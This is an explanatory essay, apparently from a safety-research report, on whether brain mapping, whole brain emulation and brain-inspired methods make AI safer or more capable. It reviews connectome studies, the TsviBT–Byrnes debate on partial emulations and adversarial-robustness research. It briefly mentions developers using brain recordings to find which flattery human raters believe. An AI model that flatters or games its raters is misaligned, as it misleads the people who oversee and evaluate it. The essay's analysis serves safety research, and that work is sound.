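IARPA's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex tests the claim about trained parameters more directly. The project is called MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. Researchers recorded from a mouse's cortex while showing it films and YouTube videos, then cut the tissue into about 25,000 slices. The map, published in ten papers in April 2025, covers more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*.

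In one of the ten papers, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues compared the wiring with the recordings. Neurons that responded to similar features of the videos were more likely to connect, even after the researchers accounted for how close the neurons' branches were. Hebb's idea would predict this, since cells that respond to the same things are often active together.

However, the researchers found a similar pattern in artificial networks they had trained to classify images. Engineers don't usually train such networks with Hebb's rule, so quite different learning algorithms can produce similar patterns. The finding advances our understanding of how the cortex is organised, but it supports Byrnes's point that trained connections are weak evidence about how training works.

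In another of the papers, Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues found that inhibitory cells connect to their targets more selectively than many scientists had expected. This finding is about architecture, so an engineer could try to build something similar into a network but would still have to decide how the connections should change.

### Can a map reveal how learning works?

Sometimes an axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses connect the same two cells, so they have been exposed to nearly the same activity. If a Hebbian rule controls their strength, they should end up about the same size. In 2019 Alessandro Motta, Moritz Helmstaedter and their colleagues measured such pairs in the mouse cortex and used them to calculate an upper limit on how much of the circuit this kind of learning could have shaped. Their static map provided evidence about a learning rule, though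 it only narrowed the possibilities.

Researchers can learn more from a brain map if they know which cells were active during learning. In 2025 Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and their colleagues labelled the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it formed a memory, then mapped their connections about a week later. The labelled cells were not much more likely to connect to each other than to other cells. Individual endings of their axons contacted more cells than usual, whether or not those cells had been active. These findings don't fit a simple version of "cells that fire together wire together", and they could help researchers choose between theories of learning.

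The electric fish study published in *Nature* in September 2026 is an even clearer example. The elephantnose fish finds prey by sensing electric fields, but its own electric pulses interfere. A cerebellum-like part of its brain learns to predict this interference and cancel it. Scientists already knew that some cells there learn quickly and others slowly. The study's map showed that the circuit always pairs the two kinds, according to *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

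Pairing a fast cell with a slow one might help because they suit different kinds of change. Suppose the fast cell corrects half of its remaining error after each pulse and the slow cell corrects 5%. If the interference changes permanently, the fast cell makes 94% of the adjustment within four pulses and the slow cell only 19%. But if the change is a single random disturbance, the fast cell needlessly makes half of the adjustment, while the slow cell makes only 5%.

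The researchers connect this finding to the way AI systems forget old skills when they learn new ones. Engineers have already tried combining fast and slow learning, so the finding may not give them a new idea. Still, the study is evidence against a strong version of Byrnes's claim, because a map of a learning region helped explain learning. But the map helped only because decades of recordings had already shown which cells learn quickly.

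Dopamine cells are harder to classify, because mapping their inputs to learn about drives also reveals something about the learning algorithm. In 2020 Claire Eschbach, Albert Cardona, Marta Zlatic and their colleagues traced all the cells that send signals to the dopamine cells of a fly larva's mushroom body, its centre for learning about smells. Some of these signals came from the senses, which helps show how the larva calculates a reward. Others came from the mushroom body's own output cells, so the dopamine cells could compare what happened with what the larva had predicted.

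The adult fly also has specialised training signals, carried by about 20 kinds of dopamine cell. If Marblestone is right that AI lacks such signals, a detailed map of how a mammal produces them could be worth more to an AI company than a map of the cortex.

The same problem occurs with maps of the mammalian brainstem. The Allen Institute traced the axons of individual cells in the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem area that sends signals to most of the brain. Its *Out of the blue* advertises the results as new insight into how the brain learns.

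Byrnes's claim is therefore strongest for a single map of an adult's cortex with no other information, and weaker for maps that also show which cells were active or what molecules they contained. Cheaper mapping would make such studies more common, because a laboratory could afford to map the same area in ten trained mice and ten untrained ones. Safety researchers also need the molecular labels, so it would be hard to improve the technology only for them.

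### Fly wiring in artificial networks

Some researchers copy the brain's wiring rather than its learning rule. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the connectome of a fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as part of an artificial network. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits but only 58% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which good convolutional networks exceed 95%.

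The paper also reports a chess result that sounds much more impressive. After training on only 10,000 games, a model containing the fly larva's wiring chose the right move 60% of the time. The paper describes this as nearly ten times better than transformers of any size, which implies that the transformers were right only about 6% of the time. The comparison measures accuracy after very little training, not energy use. The model also combined the larva's wiring with a modern network designed for data with many links, so some of the advantage may have come from that network.

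A fairer test is to compare the fly's wiring with a scrambled version. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) did this with the new map of the male fly. The researchers kept the pattern of connections and trained the strength of each one, and the network got 93% of a set of simple additions right. When they rewired it at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, accuracy fell to 68%. Similarly, *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that the fly's wiring did better on visual tasks than random networks that used equally little wiring.

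These results show that an architecture shaped by evolution can give a network a useful starting point. They don't reveal how a fly learns, since the researchers supplied the training method. They also don't show that fly wiring outperforms the best existing designs. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) found that its fly-based networks needed more calculations than ResNet18, an ordinary convolutional network from 2015. A network with few parameters can still require many calculations if it uses each parameter many times.

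Joshua Vogelstein, who helped map the larva and co-wrote the chess paper, told Axios in 2023 that the principles of learning would help people build better tools. He is now a co-founder of Flourish, which hopes that maps will help it find the brain's "core algorithm". The evidence so far suggests that maps alone won't be enough. But Flourish can combine them with recordings, and its $500 million makes it more likely that someone will quickly try out whatever maps reveal about learning.

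### Tracers, recordings and fMRI

Mapping looks better for safety when we compare it with the other ways of studying a brain.

| Method | What it measures | What it reveals about learning | What it reveals about drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Every connection in a piece of dead tissue | Architecture and trained parameters, with some traces of the learning rule | Possible circuits, usually without their chemistry |
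| Tracer | Where the cells in one place send their axons | Which areas could exchange signals | Which areas could influence a reward or reflex |
| Recording | The activity of chosen cells from moment to moment | How responses change as the animal learns | When a drive is active |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen across a living brain | Which regions change with practice | Which regions respond to food, pain or company |

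A tracer is a dye or harmless virus that travels along axons. Researchers inject it into one small area and see where it ends up. This is much cheaper than mapping a connectome, but each experiment covers only a few paths. 刘 (2026) reports in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* that a team in Switzerland and the US had to combine 547 such experiments to divide the mouse's motor cortex into 16 areas. Byrnes wrote that he would happily give up 20 fMRI papers for one good tracer paper.

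Functional MRI (fMRI) has the advantage of working on living people, whose social drives may differ from those of mice. But a typical unit in an fMRI scan is a cube of brain two millimetres wide, which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. In the mouse hypothalamus, cells for fighting and mating lie side by side, so fMRI couldn't separate them.

Recordings have taught researchers the most about learning. Schultz's recordings from monkeys and Dabney's from mice provided evidence for particular learning algorithms because the researchers could watch responses change or compare them with known rewards. Recordings also reveal drives, especially when researchers can switch the same cells on and off, as Dulac's laboratory did with isolated mice. But a laboratory has to decide where to record, and a map can suggest places nobody had thought of. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to fund new tools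 for mapping whole brains over new tools for recording from the cortex.

### A proposal to map five mammals

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, want the US government to pay for such maps. In a proposal for IFP, a Washington think tank, they ask Congress for $150 million over five years to map five whole brains and publish the results. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would pay for staff, materials and computing.

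They chose animals with very different social lives:

- A male and a female laboratory mouse would show how the sexes differ in the mammal that neuroscientists know best.
- A prairie vole would add a species that forms lasting pairs.
- A tree shrew is more closely related to primates and defends its territory fiercely.
- A naked mole-rat lives in a cooperative colony, a little like an ant's, and might have evolved a different system of rewards.

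The team would finish mapping the male mouse by the end of the second year. In the third year, it would label the reward circuits and release a viewer that AI laboratories could use. In the fourth, it would invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. Marblestone and Payne hope these circuits will help developers design better reward functions.

With so few brains, it would be hard to know which differences matter. A mole-rat cooperates more than a mouse, but it also lives underground, is nearly blind and can live for more than 30 years. Any of these could explain a difference in its wiring. A meadow vole would be a better comparison for the prairie vole because they are close relatives. The team would also have just one brain of each kind, and even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring. The maps would be more useful for suggesting experiments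 than for settling how any drive works.

The proposal also promises benefits unrelated to safety. It says the maps could provide a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips, and that the project would train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. Its final workshop would include plans for brain-inspired hardware. If that hardware worked, it would make computing cheaper for every developer, including those who do no safety research. This spillover is probably small, because brain-inspired chips have a poor record so far, but the proposal presents it as a reason to fund the work.

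Whole-brain maps would include the cortex too. The team could reduce the spillover by mapping and publishing the hypothalamus and brainstem first. Mapping only those two regions would save money but make the maps much less useful, because the striatum and amygdala contain many of the connections that Byrnes thinks tie learned ideas to innate drives.

### Costs and dates in late 2026

Nobody has mapped a whole mammal's brain yet. The largest complete map by number of neurons is of the male fly's nervous system, which has about 166,000. A mouse has about 70 million, over 400 times as many. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people were still proofreading its map when Princeton Engineering described the results.

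Balwit cites two figures for mapping a whole mouse brain, a projection of $10 billion and 15 years from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and E11's target of $100 million and five years. Marblestone and Payne expect the price to be closer to $30 million per brain in the near future. The two lower figures come from people who are developing the technology or asking for money to use it, and Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, supported the reporting for Balwit's article.

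E11 Bio (2024) adapted the Wellcome figures to show the cost of each step with electron microscopes. Taking the pictures would cost about $300 million, lining them up and tracing the cells $800 million, and proofreading between $7 billion and $21 billion. Even if barcodes removed the need for proofreading, the first two steps would still cost $1.1 billion, so E11 must also make them almost 40 times cheaper to reach $30 million.

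In 2025, E11's researchers reported a test of their barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. The barcodes made automatic tracing of labelled neurons eight times more accurate. This is encouraging, but a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the piece they used.

Other large projects focus on regions that learn. Google and its partners are mapping the mouse hippocampus and its surroundings, which make up 2–3% of the brain, according to Google Research. The work is part of a $150 million US National Institutes of Health programme. Byrnes's case for mapping depends on the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it applies much less to such projects or to the map of the visual cortex. A funder who accepts his argument should ask which part of the brain a project will map first.

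In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. A whole primate map in the 2020s now looks very unlikely. If Congress funded the five-brain project from 2027 and it kept to its schedule, the male mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028 and the full set at the end of 2031. Byrnes's main range for superintelligent brain-like AGI begins that same year, and researchers would still have to work out what the circuits do.

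## Does research on whole brain emulation reduce the danger from AI or add to it?

Some people hope brain maps will one day serve a more ambitious purpose than tracing drives, by making whole brain emulation (WBE) possible. A WBE would be a computer program that reproduces a particular brain well enough to behave as its owner would.

Whole brain emulation could help AI safety because an emulated person would already have human values. Nobody would have to design a reward function for compassion, because the copy would have the original person's innate drives and everything the person had learned from them. If engineers emulated a kind and careful safety researcher and ran the emulation at ten times the speed of a living brain, a hundred copies could do a thousand years of work in one year. Even an emulation that ran too slowly to do research might help, because an AI could study it to learn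 what people value.

Emulation would bring its own dangers, since a person who could think faster than everyone else might abuse that power. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* summarises the economist Robin Hanson's idea that an emulated worker might keep copying itself until a copy earned only what it cost to run. The values of the people with the most copies could then dominate society.

### Earlier doubts

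In 2011 a workshop linked to the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, considered whether emulation could come before AGI. Its report treated this as desirable but unrealistic, because engineers would probably learn enough from emulation research to build brain-inspired AI first. Similarly, Otto Lilienthal's 19th-century studies of storks led to gliders and then aeroplanes, without anyone building a replica of a stork.

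Nick Bostrom developed the same worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that brain-inspired AI might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch, because its builders could copy some of the brain's abilities without copying anyone's values or fully understanding what they had made.

Bostrom also pointed out that emulation wouldn't remove the need to make AI safe, because somebody would probably build another kind of AI later. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulation "not a stable resting point" for this reason, though she thought it might help people build safe AI. In an invented example, AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a 10% risk of its own but cuts the later risk from AGI to 20%. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%,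 only 2 percentage points lower than if AGI had come first.

### Emulations of worms, flies and mice

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation gives them for the same internal reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate her style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

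Under one definition, a "whole brain" model includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is difficult to model to this standard. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing connected a detailed model of 136 of those neurons to a simulated body, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. But a real worm that falls ill after eating harmful bacteria learns to avoid their smell, and the model had no way to learn this.

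The most complete fly model does include nearly the whole brain. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built it from a map of about 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts. About 90% of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments on real flies, which is impressive for such a simple model. However, the model left out the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry, and its connections never changed with experience.

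Two other fly models from 2024 relied more on machine learning. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built the motion-detecting network described in the previous section, which had about 700 trained settings. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and recorded how each change affected courtship. They then trained an artificial network with a unit for each silenced type, so that switching off a unit made the network behave like the flies with that type silenced. The trained units responded to images much as the real neurons did, although the layers feeding them did not copy the fly's wiring. Neither network kept learning after training, whereas a fly can learn to avoid a smell after a few electric shocks.

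Researchers don't yet have the wiring of the mouse brain. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons, but they filled in most of the connections using statistical rules. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory. It would fit on four to seven of the largest AI chips they consider, though moving data between the chips could slow the simulation.

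The bigger obstacle is a shortage of recordings, since the wiring alone doesn't determine what cells do. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think recordings this detailed will probably never be possible for a whole human brain. They therefore suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then using that to fill in missing details in larger brains.

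### The argument that partial success does harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, from 2026, argues that research of this kind would add to the danger from AI. Its author is apparently the AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as TsviBT. TsviBT would welcome a true human emulation, and thinks it would amount to an AGI with mostly human values. The argument against trying to build one runs roughly as follows:

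1. An emulation needs accurate models of many things, including different kinds of cell, their connections and the way they change over hours and days.
2. Some of these are much harder to measure or model than others, so researchers will succeed with some long before the rest.
3. On the way, they will therefore produce partial brain emulations (PBEs), which are programs, or the knowledge needed to write them, that reproduce some useful part or aspect of a brain.
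4. AI developers can take a PBE, enlarge it and combine it with their own methods. They don't need it to be human, only useful.
5. Human values depend on getting nearly everything right, so the abilities will be available before the values are.

TsviBT concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, while solving approximately all of it would be great. These percentages illustrate the shape of the argument and don't come from measurements. A rough formula shows what a funder would have to believe to disagree:

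net benefit = chance of finishing × benefit − chance that others exploit a PBE × harm

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of achieving very little, a 35% chance of stalling partway and a 5% chance of finishing. It produces PBEs if it either stalls partway or finishes, so the chance of producing them is 40%. If others always exploit them, the benefit of a finished emulation would have to be more than eight times the harm from that exploitation for the project to do more good than harm. If others exploit them only a quarter of the time, the benefit would have to be more than twice the harm.

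One commenter on the article replied that a sensible project would begin with flies, mice and small primates, which couldn't become dangerous superintelligences. Researchers could also check their progress by testing whether an emulated mouse behaved like a real one, while AI alignment has no equally clear test. TsviBT answered that somebody else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it, so its learning algorithm could be useful even if the mouse itself wasn't dangerous.

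This answer is good for an emulation that learns but much weaker for the fly models, which don't learn and haven't clearly improved AI. TsviBT counts even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron as a PBE, but a developer could do much less with that than with a working piece of cortex. The harmful range may therefore begin well above 5%, at about the point where researchers can reproduce learning.

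### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Machine learning could make emulation easier by filling in parts that nobody can measure. Suppose engineers have a complete map of a doctor's brain but don't know how her synapses change from day to day. They could train a network to adjust the emulation's synapses, and keep the version that made the emulation best at remembering patients and diagnosing illnesses.

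The emulated doctor might pass every test and still not learn as the real doctor would. Many learning rules could produce the right diagnosis, and training would favour whichever worked best, even if it wasn't hers. The emulation might be almost indistinguishable from her for the first minute, but after a year it would have learned a great deal by a method that no human uses. The boy in an earlier example, whose father scolded him for hitting his sister, could have drawn either of two lessons, and an emulation with a different learning rule could draw the wrong one.

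TsviBT argues that filling each gap this way weakens the claim that the emulation has human values. It also shows AI developers how to turn part of a human brain into something more capable and less human. The 2026 network that used the male fly's wiring is a harmless example. Training its connection strengths let it do simple addition but didn't make it a better copy of a fly.

The argument depends on how sensitive human values are to small errors in an emulation. TsviBT admits that the article's examples of faulty emulations are fanciful and that real medical cases would be better. One such case is Parkinson's disease, which some patients treat with drugs that imitate dopamine. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues reported that 17% of patients on these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7% of patients not on them. Dopamine is one of the chemical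 signals that Zanichelli and colleagues say most brain models still omit. But most patients on the drugs had no such problem, so an emulation could probably keep its values despite some errors, though nobody knows how many or which ones.

### Could researchers avoid producing partial emulations?

In principle, researchers could copy a person without understanding the brain or discovering a learning algorithm, by scanning every atom in a brain and simulating them all on a computer. But the scanner and computer this requires are far beyond anything that exists, and under realistic plans, researchers would save effort by working out which details matter. Byrnes, replying to TsviBT's article, points out that the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor in the original machine. A programmer who understands the game, however, can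 write a version for almost any computer.

Another commenter thought a working copy of a brain might not reveal how the brain works, just as seeing every number inside a language model hasn't given researchers a theory of intelligence. That is a fair point about discovering algorithms, but developers can also use a component they don't understand. A method that copied a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and a developer could train that piece without knowing why it worked.

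A second possibility is a single secret project that publishes nothing until it has a complete emulation. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years under wartime secrecy, and spies still passed details of the design to the Soviet Union. Emulation would probably take decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards it, so a large secret project would have to hire many of them, and their absence would be easy to notice. Some would eventually leave for other jobs. Even if none did, competitors could learn what to try from a rumour that a method had worked.

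Researchers could also emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower changes that produce learning. This would keep the most dangerous algorithm out of the program, but the emulated person couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953, had a similar impairment. He could hold a conversation and remained polite and good-humoured, but he forgot new people within minutes. His values seem to have survived, yet he couldn't have carried out a research project. An emulation whose synapses never changed would be more impaired than Molaison, who could still learn some physical skills.

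One commenter suggested linking many short-lived emulations, each of which would spend perhaps 30 seconds on a small part of a problem and then pass its answer to another. TsviBT doubts that these emulations would be more useful than language models, which can already complete some tasks that take people many hours. The emulations might be easier to trust, but only if they were accurate copies. Someone would still have to check how well thousands of 30-second answers fitted together.

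### Why the past record doesn't settle the question

TsviBT's impression is that AI developers have taken few ideas from brains so far. TsviBT thinks this is because neuroscientists have had little to offer, since brain emulation is hard and hasn't progressed very far. In 2015, for example, nobody had a working piece of cortex for developers to use. If this explanation is right, the small number of ideas taken so far doesn't undermine the claim that developers would use partial emulations.

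The argument concerns a project that is close to succeeding, which would already have put some of the brain's most valuable abilities into a computer. Some developers are now looking for those abilities. Flourish is one such developer, and TsviBT's article describes a second group, Astera Neuro, as having a similar plan and similar funding.

A commenter objected that leaks would hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from the brain. TsviBT replied that, if so, there would also be much less reason for emulation, because it is hard to see how an emulated person would save anyone unless she could do something important that AI couldn't. If she could, a leak would give AI developers a new ability.

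This reply leaves out the possibility that an emulated researcher could be no more capable than the best AI and still be valuable because people had better grounds to trust her. In that case, partial emulations might do little to advance AI, and a complete emulation could still check the work of AI systems that nobody trusted. The case for emulation would then depend almost entirely on how accurate the copy was, and accuracy is what machine learning damages most.

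### Byrnes's hope for a tie

Byrnes also expects that understanding the brain well enough to emulate it would let people build other kinds of AGI, and that somebody would probably build one before anyone emulated a brain. But in 2023 he argued that a finished map of a human brain could make the time between the two much shorter.

Suppose neuroscientists understand the brain's algorithms in 2045, and a company uses them to build AGI in 2046. If researchers begin mapping a human brain in 2045 and need 15 years, an emulation arrives in 2060 at the earliest. If they already have the map and need three years to turn it into a working program, it arrives in 2048. For emulation to come first, the neuroscientists would then have to keep their discovery secret for about three years instead of 15. Byrnes thinks this would require very good secrecy and some luck.

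He gives several reasons why the last step could take longer than three years. A chip might store memories in a different form from a brain, so engineers would have to translate the person's memories without losing any. Some memories might depend on molecules that the map left out. The emulated brain would also have to cope without the body it had learned to control. And AGI developers could replace any part they didn't understand with an artificial one, whereas an emulation would have to reproduce the original. This gives AGI an advantage however good the map is, and is close to TsviBT's main point.

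In his reply to TsviBT, Byrnes mostly agrees that a project aimed at human emulation would do more harm than good, although he holds this view weakly and would want to know the details. He disagrees about brain maps, because researchers could use one to decide which groups of neurons in the Steering Subsystem to study first. He estimates that it has a few thousand distinct groups and that scientists carefully characterise about ten more each year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

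TsviBT finds this somewhat plausible but trusts such judgements much less. Many people have justified speeding up AI slightly by promising a larger gain in safety, and TsviBT thinks the results have been bad and that funders couldn't tell in advance which promises were sound. TsviBT compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has one good car, where a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Byrnes replies that speeding up AGI should count heavily against research but not always rule it out, and that funders still have to judge each case.

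They also disagree about how much time is left. TsviBT thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. In an example with illustrative numbers, TsviBT wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment. Byrnes puts the chance of a wait that long below 50% and doubts that governments could stop basic research on new kinds of AI. Someone who shares Byrnes's view has more reason to start mapping brains now, because delaying AGI is harder and safety research has less time to succeed.

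### Would emulation arrive in time?

Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. Researchers would then need years to analyse it. If AGI arrives in the 2030s by any route, emulation will almost certainly be too late to help with the first systems.

A LessWrong user called djbinder reached a similarly discouraging conclusion in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026). He thinks emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. He also doubts that they would be clearly more trustworthy, or that they would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from living people and language models. He very roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by about three in a million, a rate of 0.3 basis points (hundredths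 of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

Most of that small benefit comes from a scenario in which governments halt AGI development worldwide long enough for emulation to mature. A leak could also do the most damage in that scenario, because AI companies would no longer be making rapid progress of their own and would badly want a laboratory's working emulation of a piece of human cortex. TsviBT regards emulation research as AGI research under another name, so a ban that exempted it could lead to the discovery the ban was meant to prevent.

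## Do other safety proposals based on the brain avoid making AI more capable?

Emulating a brain and giving a machine human drives are both long-term plans. Other safety proposals use neuroscience to improve or inspect existing kinds of AI, such as image classifiers and language models. Researchers have tried several of these proposals, so we can compare each one's effect on safety with its effect on general ability.

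Mineault and colleagues review eight proposals in their roadmap, including reward functions based on the brain and detailed brain simulations. They sort the proposals with a framework that DeepMind published in 2018, which divides the technical side of AI safety into three parts:

- Robustness means that a system copes with unexpected inputs, or at least fails harmlessly. A delivery robot should recognise a stop sign with snow on it.
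- Specification means giving a system goals that match what people want. The robot shouldn't cut through a playground because someone told it to hurry.
- Assurance means that people can check how a system works. Engineers should be able to find out why the robot stopped and whether it would stop again.

Robustness is the hardest of these to separate from capability, since a robot that recognises snow-covered signs is both safer and more useful. But inspecting the robot doesn't by itself make it better at anything.

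Mineault and colleagues write that earlier work on brain-inspired AI mostly aimed to make AI more capable. They prefer methods that add little capability, but their summary table lists the part of safety each proposal would serve without estimating how much capability it would add.

### Copying the brain's vision

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input just enough to fool an AI, as with the chihuahua that a program labelled a microwave. The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which engineers create many such images and train the network to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computing power. According to the roadmap, the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, needed about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

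In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and their colleagues tried using mouse brains instead. They recorded about 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process images, while mice looked at about 5,100 photographs. They then trained an image classifier to reduce two kinds of error at once:

total error = classification error + α × mismatch with the mouse

The mismatch compares how similarly the mouse's neurons respond to two pictures with how similarly the network's units respond to them. Suppose the similarity between responses to a fox and a dog is 0.6 in the neurons but only 0.2 in the network. In a slightly simplified version of the formula, the mismatch for this pair is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, and training changes the network to reduce it. The number α sets how much weight training gives to reducing the mismatch compared with naming the animals correctly.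 According to the roadmap, this method improved accuracy on images with added random noise by 22.5% over an ordinary network.

The improvement turned out not to require mouse data. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the V1 similarities closely followed a much simpler measure, how alike two pictures are pixel by pixel (the correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match). They replaced the mouse data with a rule that treats two pictures as alike if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, and as unrelated if it is between −0.8 and 0.8. Networks trained with this rule resisted noise and two kinds of attack about as well as networks trained on the mouse data.

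Neither version helped against SimBA, an attack that makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence. The pixel method also did worse than adversarially trained networks on badly corrupted images.

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* introduced VOneNets in 2020. Their first layers are a fixed simulation of V1, and only the later layers learn. The simulation contains edge detectors modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, plus some randomness, because real neurons' responses to the same picture vary slightly. On a combined test of attacks and corrupted images, VOneNets did 18% better than the same networks without the simulation, and 3% better than the best methods of the time. They also kept high accuracy on ordinary photographs.

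Randomness can make a defence look better than it is. An attacker usually calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's error, and noise can spoil this calculation without making the network harder to fool. The researchers therefore averaged the calculation over up to 128 random runs, which lowered accuracy only slightly. With the noise switched off, the network kept 70% of its gain. Much of the improvement was therefore real for small changes to an image, but attacks that made larger changes reduced accuracy to zero.

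Standard attacks can also miss a weakness that a tailored attack would find. One defence not based on the brain, a random mixture of networks with an extra front end, labelled about 91% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks but only 18% under an attack designed for it.

Work on both approaches has continued. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a simulation of the stages of vision before the cortex to a convolutional network. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024) reports that networks trained on human EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, showed limited but consistent improvements in resisting adversarial attacks.

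Individual visual neurons may have less robustness to adversarial images for AI to copy than people assume. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations*, found a way to aim adversarial images directly at neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of adversarially trained networks. If the monkeys themselves are hard to fool, the protection may come from how their brains combine signals from many neurons, and training a network to imitate one visual area could miss it.

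Mineault and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a simulation, with an already robust network standing in for the brain. A second network learned to classify simple artificial patterns. Under attack, it got 45% right after ordinary training, 62% when it also matched the robust network's internal similarities, and 68% after adversarial training. Using both methods added at most one more percentage point. Still, they estimate that gaining that point through adversarial training alone could take about twice as much computing power. But in a harder test, the benefit shrank and then vanished as they made the simulated brain recordings noisier.

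To deal with noise, they propose a "digital twin", a network that learns to predict how an animal's neurons will respond to any picture. They estimate that predicting 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses would take about 3 hours of recording in a monkey's V1, 8 hours in a mouse's V1, and 26 hours in the monkey's V4, a later visual area.

These networks have done little to make AI more capable so far, because they don't learn faster or solve new problems. A company that makes military drones might want a camera system that a painted pattern can't fool, but adversarial training would work better for that than these networks. The effect on capabilities could grow if digital twins revealed why people are so hard to fool, since the same principle might help a machine recognise a new object from one or two examples.

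### Training AI on brain recordings

Most training data records what people said or did, but not how they reached their decision. Suppose two people say that a lie was acceptable, one because it spared somebody's feelings and the other because nobody would find out. A language model trained only on their answers can't learn that their reasons differed.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings might capture some of the process behind a decision. Developers could then fine-tune a model on the recordings, that is, train it further after its main training. They hope this would help most with things people find hard to explain or may want to hide, such as moral judgements and motives.

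The best results so far come from speech models. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about 6.4 hours of stories. They fine-tuned three families of speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper, to predict the listeners' brain activity from the sound. Afterwards, the models' internal activity more closely matched activity in the brain's language areas, and the models relied less on simple features of the sound. They also got better at recognising speech and identifying the type of sentence they heard.

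This success is awkward for a safety proposal because the researchers improved the models' performance but did not test whether the models had become safer.

In an experiment closer to safety, researchers fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. Mineault and colleagues report a null result and think there may have been too little data.

Collecting enough brain recordings will be difficult, because researchers can also get information by asking people questions. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that many kinds of human behaviour convey at most 10 bits of information per second. The best fMRI result they list is about 7 bits per second. Electrodes inside the brain have reached about 13, but they require surgery.

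With invented prices of $20 an hour for a human rater and $600 an hour for a scanner, the rater could provide up to 1,800 bits per dollar and the scanner about 42. Because of noise, researchers also need to record each person for tens or even hundreds of hours. One project recorded people watching six seasons of *Friends*, or roughly 50 hours.

Brain recordings could be worth the extra cost when raters' judgments are unreliable. For example, if raters praise a flattering answer, a recording might show that they didn't believe it. But a developer could use the same recording to find out which flattery raters do believe.

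The Foresight Institute invites grant proposals to fine-tune models on brain activity, and says that models informed by neuroscience already show benefits for robustness and alignment. The evidence for robustness is modest, and there is much less for alignment. So far, fine-tuning on brain recordings has a better record of improving capability than safety.

### Self-other overlap

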